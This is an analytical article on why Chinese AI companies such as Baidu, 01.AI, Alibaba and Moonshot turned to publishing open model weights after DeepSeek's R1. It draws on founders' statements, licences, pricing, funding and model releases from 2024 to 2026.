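# How Chinese AI companies turned to open weights after DeepSeek

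## Liang Wenfeng's case for open weights, and the Chinese market before 2025

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, its founder and chief executive, made his fortune with a quantitative hedge fund called High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and let anyone download it, alter it and sell what they built with it. Several Chinese companies changed course in the months that followed. Baidu, a search company that had defended keeping models private, began to publish its own. Alibaba sped up the releases of its Qwen models, the start-up Moonshot published its Kimi models, and 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training large models and built on DeepSeek's.

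Liang had been arguing for publication since at least mid-2024. His influence could explain the turn to open weights, but so could chip shortages, competition and state policy. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what Liang argued and what Chinese companies were already doing before R1 appeared.

### What a company gives away, and what it can still sell

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training. A model has open weights if its developer lets others download these numbers, so that they can run and modify the model on their own machines. Strictly, open source also requires the code and data needed to study and rebuild the model. Chinese firms and the press often say "open source" when they mean open weights, and so does Liang. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a technical report but not the training data.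 The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through an app or an API, a paid connection through which software sends requests to the model. What others may do with open weights also depends on the licence. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use, including commercial use.

A company that gives its weights away can still charge for running them. Running large models takes expensive chips and skilled engineers, so many customers would rather pay for an API. A company that rents out computing power, as Alibaba does, can also profit when customers run a free model on its servers. Releasing weights also helps a company's reputation and recruitment, though nobody can reliably measure how much.

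ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, points out that DeepSeek earns nothing when a business installs an MIT-licensed model on its own machines, so its corporate income must come from API use, which for a long time brought in little. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that a day's traffic would earn $562,027 at R1's full list price, with a profit margin of 545%. That would be about $205 million a year. Actual revenue was far lower. The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* implies roughly $7 million for all of 2025, even though R1 made the company famous that year.

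### The price war of May 2024

DeepSeek first unsettled its Chinese competitors with low prices. In May 2024 it released V2, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network for each piece of text. V2 also had a new attention mechanism (the component that relates each word to the others) that needed 5 to 13% as much memory as the common design. These savings cut the cost of running the model to 1 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. These figures come from the introduction to an interview Liang gave in July 2024 to an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates the interview and its introduction in full.

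Zhipu, another start-up, cut a price within five days, but according to Liang only on an entry-level product. He considered ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the first real follower, because it matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their prices. Liang said DeepSeek had not planned to set off these cuts. By his account, it had worked out its costs and added a small margin, while the larger companies, whose costs were much higher, ended up subsidising their customers.

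DeepSeek's rivals copied its price but not its policy of releasing weights. Baidu continued to defend closed models, and ByteDance's models were still closed two years later, according to Liang. In 2024, a cheap and capable model with open weights was evidently not enough to make a competitor release its own weights.

Other Chinese companies were already publishing model weights. Alibaba released Qwen models, and TechNode's *DeepSeek launches new AI model with 671 billion parameters rivaling GPT-4o* (2024) compared DeepSeek's next model with one of them, the open Qwen2.5-72B. 01.AI had published its Yi models. Baidu, whose chief executive Robin Li argued publicly for closed models, did not release the weights of its flagship, and Moonshot offered Kimi only as a service.

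### Liang's argument in July 2024

The interviewer asked Liang how DeepSeek, as a business, could have a moat, or lasting protection against competitors, if it gave its inventions away.

Liang answered that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. R1 soon gave this claim some support. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first shown only four months earlier. But a company whose model has been matched can still be ahead with a newer one, and it can earn a great deal from a lead of several months if it keeps renewing that lead. Liang partly conceded this in the same interview when he said that Nvidia's chips contain no real secrets, but that its moat remains wide because a new team needs time to reach the next generation.

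This is why he located DeepSeek's moat in its staff. They build up know-how together and form an organisation that can keep inventing, which a competitor cannot get by downloading the weights. That seems right, but it explains only how DeepSeek could survive publishing its weights, not what it gained by doing so, since a company with such a team could equally well keep them closed. Staff can also leave. From the second half of 2025, larger companies tried to recruit DeepSeek's core researchers with packages worth tens of millions of yuan, and in some cases around 100 million, according to *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. DeepSeek had no mature share-option scheme to help retain them.

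Liang also said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing its models and papers. He argued that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that contributing earns a company respect and makes it a more attractive place to work. He described publication as "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". Sun (2025), a media scholar in Sydney, uses the word "honour" in translating the same passage, which emphasizes how little of it concerns money.

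For DeepSeek in 2024 the claim was close to true. High-Flyer funded the company, which had no outside investors, and Liang told the interviewer that the problem was the American bans on shipping advanced chips and had never been money. He had no revenue target that free downloads could endanger. Other start-ups were spending investors' money and had to show sales, so every customer able to run the model independently was a possible loss. By 2026 Huxiu was listing this among DeepSeek's own weaknesses, since many companies deployed its models themselves and bypassed the paid API.

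Finally, Liang wanted an ecosystem in which other companies would build products on DeepSeek's models while DeepSeek kept to research. He also thought Chinese chipmakers struggled because they had no technical community around them and worked from second-hand information. This gave him a positive reason to publish, because a chipmaker needs the model itself to adapt its hardware to it, whereas software companies can build on a closed model through an API.

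The interviewer reminded Liang that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both started open and turned closed. "We will not change to closed source," Liang replied, adding that a strong technical ecosystem had to come first. He attached no date or condition to the promise, but his reason for it leaves open what a company might do once the ecosystem exists.

### V3 and R1

On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek (2024) released V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active at a time. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, used 14.8 trillion tokens. The weights were free to download, but under DeepSeek's own license, the "Deepseek License Agreement (Version 1.0)" (The Decoder, *Deepseek V3 emerges as China's most powerful open-source language model to date*).

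R1 followed less than four weeks later under the standard MIT licence. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) told users to "distill & commercialize freely". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and DeepSeek published six smaller models it had made from R1 this way. The permission also covered outputs bought through the API, so a competitor could train on R1's answers without running R1. The API opened the same day, at 16 yuan per million output tokens, according to the translated announcement in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*.

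DeepSeek had already published the weights of V2 and V3 before January 2025. The January release differed in that the model was comparable with one of OpenAI's best and the licence contained almost nothing that a company's lawyers would object to.

### What Liang told investors in 2026

DeepSeek, until then funded only by the hedge fund, closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, worth about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang put in some 20 billion yuan of it himself. The main outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Huxiu attributes the decision to raise money to the poaching of staff, the cost of computing power and stronger competition from the large internet companies. Liang kept control because investors bought into a partnership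 he manages rather than into DeepSeek directly.

In May, while the round was still open, Liang had spoken to investors online for four hours. A transcript began to circulate in July. It is the fullest statement of his views since 2024, but software evidently produced it, since it garbles model names and breaks off in mid-sentence. The copy in Gelonghui's *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* opens with a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), relaying the state-owned outlet Yicai, gives the same two main points: DeepSeek will probably keep its most advanced models open, and openness is compatible with making money.

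On the first point, the Chinese text is more hedged than the promise of 2024. Liang says that DeepSeek will publish models and that its strongest "may" be open too, because he sees no benefit in closing it. He is firmer that DeepSeek publishes the same model it runs for its own customers and does not hold back a better version. He also says that another company, whose name is blanked out in the circulated copy, publishes models as if forced to, whereas DeepSeek intended to from the start. If the transcript is accurate, Liang did not believe that every company publishing models had come to share his view.

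Liang's commercial argument had become much more specific. He said that DeepSeek prices its API so that a server pays for itself in ten months. He equated this with a six-fold profit, which fits a server that lasts 60 months. Anyone may take the weights and offer a competing service, but Liang thought that other companies could not run the model nearly as cheaply and would lose money at DeepSeek's price. He added that if DeepSeek wanted a hundred-fold profit, a competitor with twenty times its costs could undercut it, and publishing the weights would then hurt DeepSeek. By this reasoning, a developer can safely publish its weights as long as it is unusually efficient and accepts a limited margin.

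The weak point in Liang's argument is the size of DeepSeek's cost advantage. He guessed that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs were "several times" DeepSeek's, but a host with costs three times as high would still make money by charging six times DeepSeek's cost. His better evidence came from 2025, when Tencent offered DeepSeek's model to consumers. Tencent had far more traffic, but Liang said DeepSeek kept its users.

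In *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, Feng (2026) identified "restraint" as the broader theme behind the arithmetic. Liang reasoned that AI might one day account for a tenth of economic output, and that no company could keep that much for itself. He thought a company that aimed for 5% of the economy would lose to one that was happy with 1%. He counted both publishing and low prices as restraint, and said that doubling the price would nearly double revenue because customers would still buy about as much.

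He soon tested that last claim. In August DeepSeek raised its API prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5, and customers stayed, according to The News International's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek hits $1 billion annualized revenue run rate* (2026). Annualised revenue rose from under $500 million to $1 billion within a few months. If costs had not changed, the six-fold return would have risen to roughly 14- to 27-fold, close to the level at which, by Liang's own reasoning, outside hosts start to compete. Costs probably rose, though, since Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive. The price increase came about three months after Liang had recommended restraint on pricing to investors. DeepSeek was still releasing its weights openly: ChinaTalk reported in August that every DeepSeek model since R1 had come out under the MIT licence.

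The leak angered Liang, and DeepSeek suspended its second funding round, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*. The round went ahead in the autumn and raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors. State-owned institutions supplied about 27% of it, compared with 2% of the first round, according to Yang (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*.

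## Baidu and 01.AI: two companies that abandoned their earlier strategy

The heads of Baidu and 01.AI both cited DeepSeek as a reason for changing strategy in early 2025. The dates support Baidu's explanation better than 01.AI's.

### Robin Li's case for closed models

Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and claimed more than 100 million users by the end of that year (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*). The Ernie models behind it were closed, and throughout 2024 Robin Li defended that policy, arguing that closed models were more capable than open ones and cheaper to use. He also thought that open models would not benefit from outside contributions as open-source software does. Programmers can send fixes for an open-source program to its maintainers, who add them to the next version. Retraining an open model produces a different set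 of weights, which the original developer has no simple way to merge with its own. Li also considered closed models the only viable way to make money, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026).

The claim about cost can hold even though open weights are free, because most of a user's expense comes from running the model. A developer with a very large private model can distil it into smaller ones that cost much less to run. Kai-Fu Lee described this practice in a January 2025 interview, translated in Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). He believed the American company Anthropic was keeping its largest model to itself for this purpose, partly because competitors had been distilling it too.

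R1 most clearly undermined Li's claim about capability. Baidu added R1 to its search engine, the core of its business, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune. It probably would not have done so if its own closed models had been clearly better.

The result on cost was mixed. DeepSeek's prices showed that an open model could be very cheap, but the savings came from its engineering, which a closed developer could also have used. If Liang is right that other companies cannot run DeepSeek's models nearly as cheaply, customers usually do best to buy an open model from its developer, as they must with a closed one.

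R1 did not disprove Li's point about outside contributions, since DeepSeek's own staff trained the model. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts about 6,000 models that other developers had built on DeepSeek's by mid-2025, but these are separate variants that DeepSeek cannot simply merge into its next release. Li changed his mind because DeepSeek had gained users and attention by publishing its models.

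### The reversal in February 2025

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after R1 came out, Li told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that "innovation can't be planned" and that a company can only create an environment that favours it, Lim reported. He also insisted that companies had to keep investing in cloud infrastructure and technology. Three days later Baidu announced that it would publish the Ernie 4.5 series from 30 June.

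Analysts asked Robin Li about the decision on an earnings call on 18 February. He answered that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption", because people try an open model out of curiosity. He also said that the decision reflected Baidu's confidence in its technology, and that any model, open or closed, becomes valuable only when it solves real problems at scale. *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5*, by the TMTPost reporter Li (2025), gives the fullest account of the call.

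So he had changed his mind about how to win users. In these remarks he did not withdraw the claim that outsiders do little to improve an open model, or talk about honour and culture as Liang did. But he named DeepSeek as the reason for the reversal, which few executives would do with a competitor, and the announcement came less than four weeks after R1. Of the companies that changed course, Baidu offers the most direct evidence of DeepSeek's influence.

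### What Baidu released, and what it stood to gain

Baidu launched Ernie 4.5 on 16 March 2025, along with X1, a reasoning model similar to R1. It also made every tier of its chatbot free, ahead of schedule. That spring it released "Turbo" versions of both models and cut its already low prices by 80%, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s Baidu declares war on OpenAI and others* (2025).

Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5 on 30 June, as promised. The Decoder counted ten variants, ranging from 0.3 billion parameters to 424 billion, with 47 billion active at a time in the largest. All of them came under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, along with tools for adapting and running them. The pretrained-only version of one of the larger models beat the equivalent version of DeepSeek's V3 on 22 of 28 tests. But V3 was by then six months old, and Baidu published no comparison with R1 or the leading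 American models. It also left out X1, its direct competitor to R1, although Li had said that publishing "the best models" helps adoption.

Baidu had its own reasons to want wider adoption. Chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot had overtaken Ernie Bot well before R1. In mid-2025, Ernie had about 23 million monthly users, compared with 83 million for ByteDance's Doubao, and its API had 18% of the market, compared with DeepSeek's 34%, according to SiliconANGLE. Apple had considered Baidu as a partner for its AI features in China, but was reportedly struggling to make Baidu's model work on iPhones and looking at Alibaba instead. Investors heard this two days before Baidu announced its new policy.

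Baidu's income was also shifting from advertising to cloud services. In the last quarter of 2024, its advertising revenue fell by 7% while its cloud revenue grew by 26%. Like Alibaba, Baidu could earn money from customers who ran its free models on its cloud servers. Hugging Face identifies two other Baidu products that stood to benefit. One is PaddlePaddle, Baidu's software framework for building AI models, which was already open source. The other is its line of Kunlun AI chips, made by a subsidiary that announced plans for a stock market listing in January 2026. A developer who uses Ernie with Baidu's tools is more likely to buy Baidu's chips.

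These factors make publication a sensible choice for Baidu, but they do not explain the timing. In 2024, Baidu already had the cloud business, the framework and the chips, and was losing users, yet Li was still arguing for closed models. The Apple report was new, but one doubtful partnership seems a weak reason to publish a whole family of models. R1 better explains why Baidu acted in February 2025.

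### Ernie after version 4.5

Baidu unveiled Ernie 5.0 in November 2025 and later released Ernie 5.1. It appears to have kept the weights of both closed, because ChinaTechNews's account of the change in policy goes straight from Ernie 4.5 to Ernie 5.5. For about a year, then, Baidu's published weights were a generation behind the flagship models it sold access to.

Baidu returned to open weights on 5 November 2026, when it published Ernie 5.5 Flash Base. The model has 280 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, and had only been pretrained. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) says the company hopes to spare other developers the cost of large-scale pretraining, so that they can spend their money on the further training they need. In 2024 Li had seen little value in what outsiders do with an open model, but Baidu released this one specifically for them to work on.

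Baidu made a finished version, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, available through its API on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that the weights followed on 24 November under Apache 2.0, with separate licence terms for the Base model. The gap between launch and publication of the weights was thirteen days, down from fifteen weeks for Ernie 4.5. But this model is smaller than the largest Ernie 4.5, and developers generally use the name "Flash" for the faster and cheaper models in a family.

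Baidu has not opened all its models. At its annual conference on 12 November it also introduced a model for search and complex tasks and another for making video, and offered both to business customers through its API, according to 财经网's *百度世界2026* (2026). At the same event it formally launched a marketplace where customers can buy access to many companies' models. In its first month the marketplace was handling more than 50 million calls a day. Baidu can therefore earn money even when customers choose another company's model, so it loses less by giving away its own.

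Publishing weights has not restored Baidu's old position. According to TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026), management said in August 2026 that Ernie would "return" to the top tier, a tacit admission that it had dropped out. 魏 and 鲁 (2026) report in *百度要建AI新工厂* that second-quarter revenue was about 31.3 billion yuan, 4% lower than a year earlier. 李 (2026), in *百度做AI，是“赶晚集”还是长期主义？*, cites figures showing that the average Ernie user opened the app fewer than 20 times in September, against 72 for Doubao and about 66 for DeepSeek. App use is an imperfect test of Robin Li's claim about adoption, since the people who download weights are mostly developers. But he had drawn his lesson from DeepSeek, and Baidu's open model did not bring it a mass audience as DeepSeek's had.

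### 01.AI's retreat began before R1

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded 01.AI in March 2023. That November it published Yi-6B and Yi-34B, models with 6 and 34 billion parameters (TMTPost, *AI Pioneer Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI Unveils Open Source Model*, 2023). Strong test results helped the company reach a $1 billion valuation within eight months.

01.AI then moved towards closed models. On 13 May 2024 it launched Yi-Large, a much bigger model, without releasing its weights. It sold access through an API for $2.50 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens (Rai, 2024, *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’*). At the launch, Lee announced that 01.AI had started training a still larger successor, Yi-XLarge (Pandaily, *01.AI Releases A Trillion Parameter Closed-Source Large Model ‘Yi-Large’*).

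01.AI never released the successor. In the January 2025 interview, Lee said that the company had given it up between May and June 2024, after realising that Yi-Large was neither fast nor cheap. It turned to Yi-Lightning, a mixture-of-experts model launched in October 2024 at a thirtieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o. By the third quarter of 2024, he said, 01.AI had concluded that it should leave the largest models to big companies, and it opened talks with Alibaba, one of its investors.

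In mid-December 2024, 01.AI told its pretraining and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them, and by the end of the month Alibaba had made them offers, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. 01.AI and Alibaba announced a joint laboratory on 2 January 2025. Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* cites sources who said Alibaba had agreed on a price for a team of about 60, which Lee denied. Whether or not they had agreed on a sale, 01.AI had stopped pursuing very large models before R1 came out on 20 January.

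The earlier date, mid-2024, comes from Lee himself, who was losing most of his researchers and so had reason to present that as a long-standing plan. Some evidence from the time supports him. On the day Yi-Large came out, he told Bloomberg that 01.AI cared more about affordable AI than about massive models. *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, TMTPost, 2024) reports that in early December he predicted the industry's attention would move from foundation models to applications in 2025.

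Lee's main reason was money. He said computing power for huge models cost $200 million to $300 million a year, while 01.AI's 2024 revenue was a little over 100 million yuan ($14 million). He also mentioned limited access to chips and diminishing returns from making models larger. DeepSeek may have played some part even then, because its V2 set off the price war the same month Lee began to have doubts, but he did not say so. When the interviewer brought up DeepSeek, Lee praised it and said its strengths were similar to 01.AI's.

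R1 did end 01.AI's remaining pretraining. In an interview that Wallstreetcn published on 9 January, eleven days before R1's release, Lee insisted that the company would keep training models up to the size of Yi-Lightning and that a second version was in progress. But he said a company should stop pretraining once its results are no better than those of open models. He thought Yi-Lightning still passed this test.

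Later accounts treat the two decisions as one. According to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (2026), DeepSeek's releases destroyed the economics of training, and Lee then conceded the race. That order is right for the smaller models but wrong for the very large ones, because by then 01.AI was already handing over the staff who would have trained them.

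### Lee's bet on DeepSeek

By March 2025 Lee was calling DeepSeek the "primary bet" of 01.AI. He said Chinese chief executives had begun asking for DeepSeek's models in late January, according to The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*. 01.AI would adapt the models for companies in finance, gaming and law. Lee compared DeepSeek to the kernel, or inner core, of the Windows operating system, and wanted 01.AI to supply the surrounding software, which would connect a model to a company's documents and make it usable for employees.

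At a forum in Beijing at the end of the month, Lee declared that "the closed-source route is unsustainable", DIGITIMES reporters Liang and Li wrote in *China hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek, says 01.AI CEO Kai-Fu Lee*. He said that OpenAI had spent $7 billion on operations in 2024 and that DeepSeek needed about 2% of that, so OpenAI had to charge for something its competitor could afford to give away. Lee had a commercial interest in this view, since he was now selling a product built on open models, having sold a closed one ten months earlier.

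The largest counterexample is a Chinese company, ByteDance, which kept its main models closed. Its chatbot, Doubao, had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, more than three times as many as DeepSeek's app. In March 2025 Lee himself predicted that ByteDance would be one of China's three remaining major model developers, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to TechNode, even though it was following the route he called unsustainable. His statements are more consistent if he meant that a start-up cannot support itself with a closed model. In a Reuters interview carried by The News, he said that investing in proprietary models had become "courageous" for start-ups.

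The forecast has not come true so far. Of the start-ups Lee left out, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong. Moonshot reached a valuation of $50 billion and plans to list in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). Baidu and Tencent still develop models, and Hugging Face names four companies that began training and releasing their own models after R1: the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan, and the media platforms Xiaohongshu and Bilibili. Lee set no deadline, and he was right that the three companies he named would be strong. By September 2026 each had a chatbot with more than 100 million monthly users.

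He was right that free models make it harder to earn back the cost of pretraining, but he overlooked that they also make it cheaper to develop a good model, because the newcomers can study published methods and start from published weights. Hugging Face says companies that had only made applications began building models because strong reasoning had become cheaply available and they could adapt a model to their own business.

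### 01.AI in 2026

01.AI has since added Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM to the DeepSeek models it adapts. It sells the adapted models inside software that lets executives search and analyse their company's data. Its main product is called "Boss AI". Customers run the software on their own premises, which open weights make possible. About half of 01.AI's business comes from outside China. In September 2026 it closed its public API, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026).

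The company had about 240 employees in July 2026. A promotional article, 格隆汇's *李开复：不止于“中国版Palantir”，零一万物想重新定义企业AI服务的边界* (2026), gives audited revenue of 250 million yuan for 2025, about two and a half times the 2024 figure. It also reports orders of more than 1.5 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026, which will count as revenue only as the company delivers the work. Lee expects a profit in 2027 and hopes to list the company in Hong Kong that year. In October 2026 state-backed investors in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, agreed to invest several hundred million yuan in 01.AI, which will set up its headquarters there.

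## Alibaba and Moonshot: two companies that competed by publishing models

Unlike Baidu, Alibaba had not defended closed models. Its first language model, Tongyi Qianwen, was closed, but Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* reports that a side project called Qwen was attracting a fast-growing community of developers by late 2023. Alibaba published Qwen's weights on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and ModelScope. It had been releasing open models for more than a year when R1 appeared, so DeepSeek can only have changed how fast it released them and which ones it chose. The start-up Moonshot, by contrast, changed its policy after R1.

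### Alibaba's releases in 2025

Alibaba's first flagship after R1, Qwen2.5-Max, was a closed model released in January 2025. Customers could use it only through Alibaba's chatbot and cloud API (*Alibaba Qwen 2.5*). In April Alibaba published the weights of eight Qwen3 models. *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1* suggested that they might replace R1 as the best open model, and *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race* (Ding, 2025) treated the launch as a response to DeepSeek. In July Alibaba published three more models, less than two weeks after Moonshot's Kimi K2 had beaten other open models at agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to complete a job in many steps (*Qwen3’s Agentic Advance*).

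| 2025 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| 29 April | Qwen3, eight models with up to 235 billion parameters | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| July | Updated Qwen3-235B, and Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| September | Qwen3-Max, with 1 trillion parameters | Closed |
| September | Qwen3-VL for images and video, and Qwen3-Omni, which adds audio | Open, Apache 2.0 |

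Alibaba gave away most of its models but kept the Max line for paying customers. Competitors seem to have influenced when Alibaba released models, but probably had less influence on what it built, since nobody can plan and train a large model in under two weeks.

### How Alibaba earns money from free models

Until August 2026 Alibaba charged developers who ran Qwen on its cloud, while those who ran it in their own data centres mostly paid nothing, according to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？阿里千问拟向大客户收费* (2026). A developer can try a small Qwen model on a single computer without asking permission. If a product built on it succeeds, it needs far more computing power than the developer owns, which Alibaba rents out.

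Unlike DeepSeek, which depends on its own API, Alibaba earns money from any model that runs on its servers, including DeepSeek's. It therefore gains when open models in general become popular.

Alibaba's cloud business has grown quickly. Between July and September 2026, AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan ($2.67 billion), or 49% of the cloud unit's recurring revenue from outside customers. AI revenue had more than doubled from a year earlier for thirteen quarters in a row, so the growth began in mid-2023, well before R1. These figures come from the earnings call transcribed in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026). The figures don't show how much of the revenue is due to free models, because they also cover closed models and computing power that Alibaba rents to other AI companies.

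Open weights can bring customers to Alibaba's cloud, but other cloud companies can host Qwen too. Recode China AI reports that ByteDance has been taking AI cloud business from Alibaba without releasing the weights of its main models.

### Kimi before and after R1

Yang Zhilin, a researcher who had worked at Google and Meta, founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023. Its Kimi chatbot came out that October and became known for handling long documents. By the following spring it could process two million Chinese characters at once, according to The Wire China.

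Moonshot bought much of Kimi's growth with advertising. 李 (2026) reports in *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* that the company sometimes spent more than 100 million yuan a month between September and December 2024. A person who had seen internal reviews told 李 that very few users from some of these campaigns came back after a day or a week, and that many left once they had collected their reward points. Moonshot nevertheless had its marketing planned through February 2025.

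Moonshot launched its reasoning model k1.5 on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek published R1. R1 attracted enormous attention with almost no advertising, while k1.5 went nearly unnoticed. Moonshot soon changed its promotion plans. Tony Peng, who writes Recode China AI, told The Wire China that the company lost momentum after R1, though Kimi's trouble keeping users had begun earlier.

The two launches differed in more than whether the model was open. R1 was the first model to show users its reasoning, and Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* attributes its wide spread outside the technical community to this. A closed chatbot could also have shown its reasoning. Moonshot had recognised the potential of long reasoning early on, as one of its researchers disclosed in February 2025, but had put long documents first because reasoning took so much time and computing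 power. It raised the priority of reasoning only after OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024.

After R1, Moonshot began publishing its models. The Wire China presents this as a response to DeepSeek, and quotes the Princeton researcher Kyle Chan as saying that once a leading company does something, "it's safer to follow that path than to not". The timing fits, but Moonshot did not respond to The Wire China's request for comment, so the evidence is weaker than for Baidu, whose chief executive named DeepSeek as the reason.

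### What Kimi K2 took from DeepSeek

Moonshot published Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025. Its engineers say it relied heavily on DeepSeek's model, according to The Wire China. Like V3, K2 is a mixture of experts, and it uses the memory-saving attention mechanism that DeepSeek introduced with V2. Moonshot mainly changed the proportions, raising the number of experts, the parts of the network that the model can switch between, from 256 to 384. K2 therefore has 1 trillion parameters, about one and a half times as many as V3, but only 32 billion are active at a time, compared with V3's 37 billion.

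Copying DeepSeek's design saved Moonshot a lot of work. A company that develops its own design has to test many variants in training runs, and a variant that works in a small model may fail in a large one. DeepSeek had shown that its design worked at full scale, and had published the weights and a report explaining how it built the model. Companies that hosted V3 also had software that could run a model with the same structure.

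Moonshot still had to pay for training. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, more than the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used for V3, but K2 has fewer active parameters, so by this measure it took about 9% less computation. Interconnects found that K2 clearly outperformed V3 on several tests, including some of programming and mathematics.

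Some of this improvement was Moonshot's own work. The company used Muon, a relatively unproven optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training). Yang said that one of the main breakthroughs was getting more out of each piece of training data. Moonshot could put more of its effort into such improvements because it did not have to invent a new architecture.

K2 suggests that DeepSeek can lose its lead by publishing its models and papers, although Liang had said it loses nothing by doing so. Interconnects considered K2 the best open model available "by a clear margin". By that assessment, a competitor had used DeepSeek's design to overtake it less than seven months after V3. DeepSeek could build on K2 in turn, because Moonshot also published its model's weights.

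K2's licence was MIT plus a requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Interconnects called the licence "somewhat annoying" but easy to comply with. The requirement costs users nothing and gives Moonshot publicity that it had previously bought with advertising.

K2 revived Moonshot, and by August 2025 the model had 50 million users across Kimi's website and app, according to an estimate cited by The Wire China. Moonshot charged $3.10 per million tokens for the latest version of K2, when OpenAI charged $11.25 for its standard model. Investors valued Moonshot at $3.3 billion in September 2025 and at $50 billion in 2026.

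### Kimi K3, and a licence that charges large hosts

Moonshot kept updating K2. It published a reasoning version, K2 Thinking, in November 2025 and had reached K2.7 Code by June 2026. That month, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) described the Chinese race to build very large models.

In an internal letter at the end of 2025, Yang had also written that Moonshot would concentrate on agents in 2026 and stop aiming for the largest number of users. He wanted to train models and agent products together, so that K3 would have abilities its competitors lacked. At a conference in January 2026, he argued that intelligence is not a standard product like electricity, because people disagree about what good intelligence is. Models can therefore have what he called "taste", and compete on more than price. This is a reason to expect several AI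 companies to survive, but it does not protect a company that publishes its weights from other hosts, which can offer the same model.

Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). K3's API cost a third as much as Fable 5's. People shared browser games that K3 made in a single attempt, and a Moonshot employee told 李 that the response exceeded the company's expectations.

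Demand also exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch. It published the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of the software it had used for training. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publication lets K3 spread far beyond Moonshot's computers. The usual objection to open weights, that customers will go to other hosts, is weaker for a company that has to turn customers away, because it could not have served some of those customers anyway.

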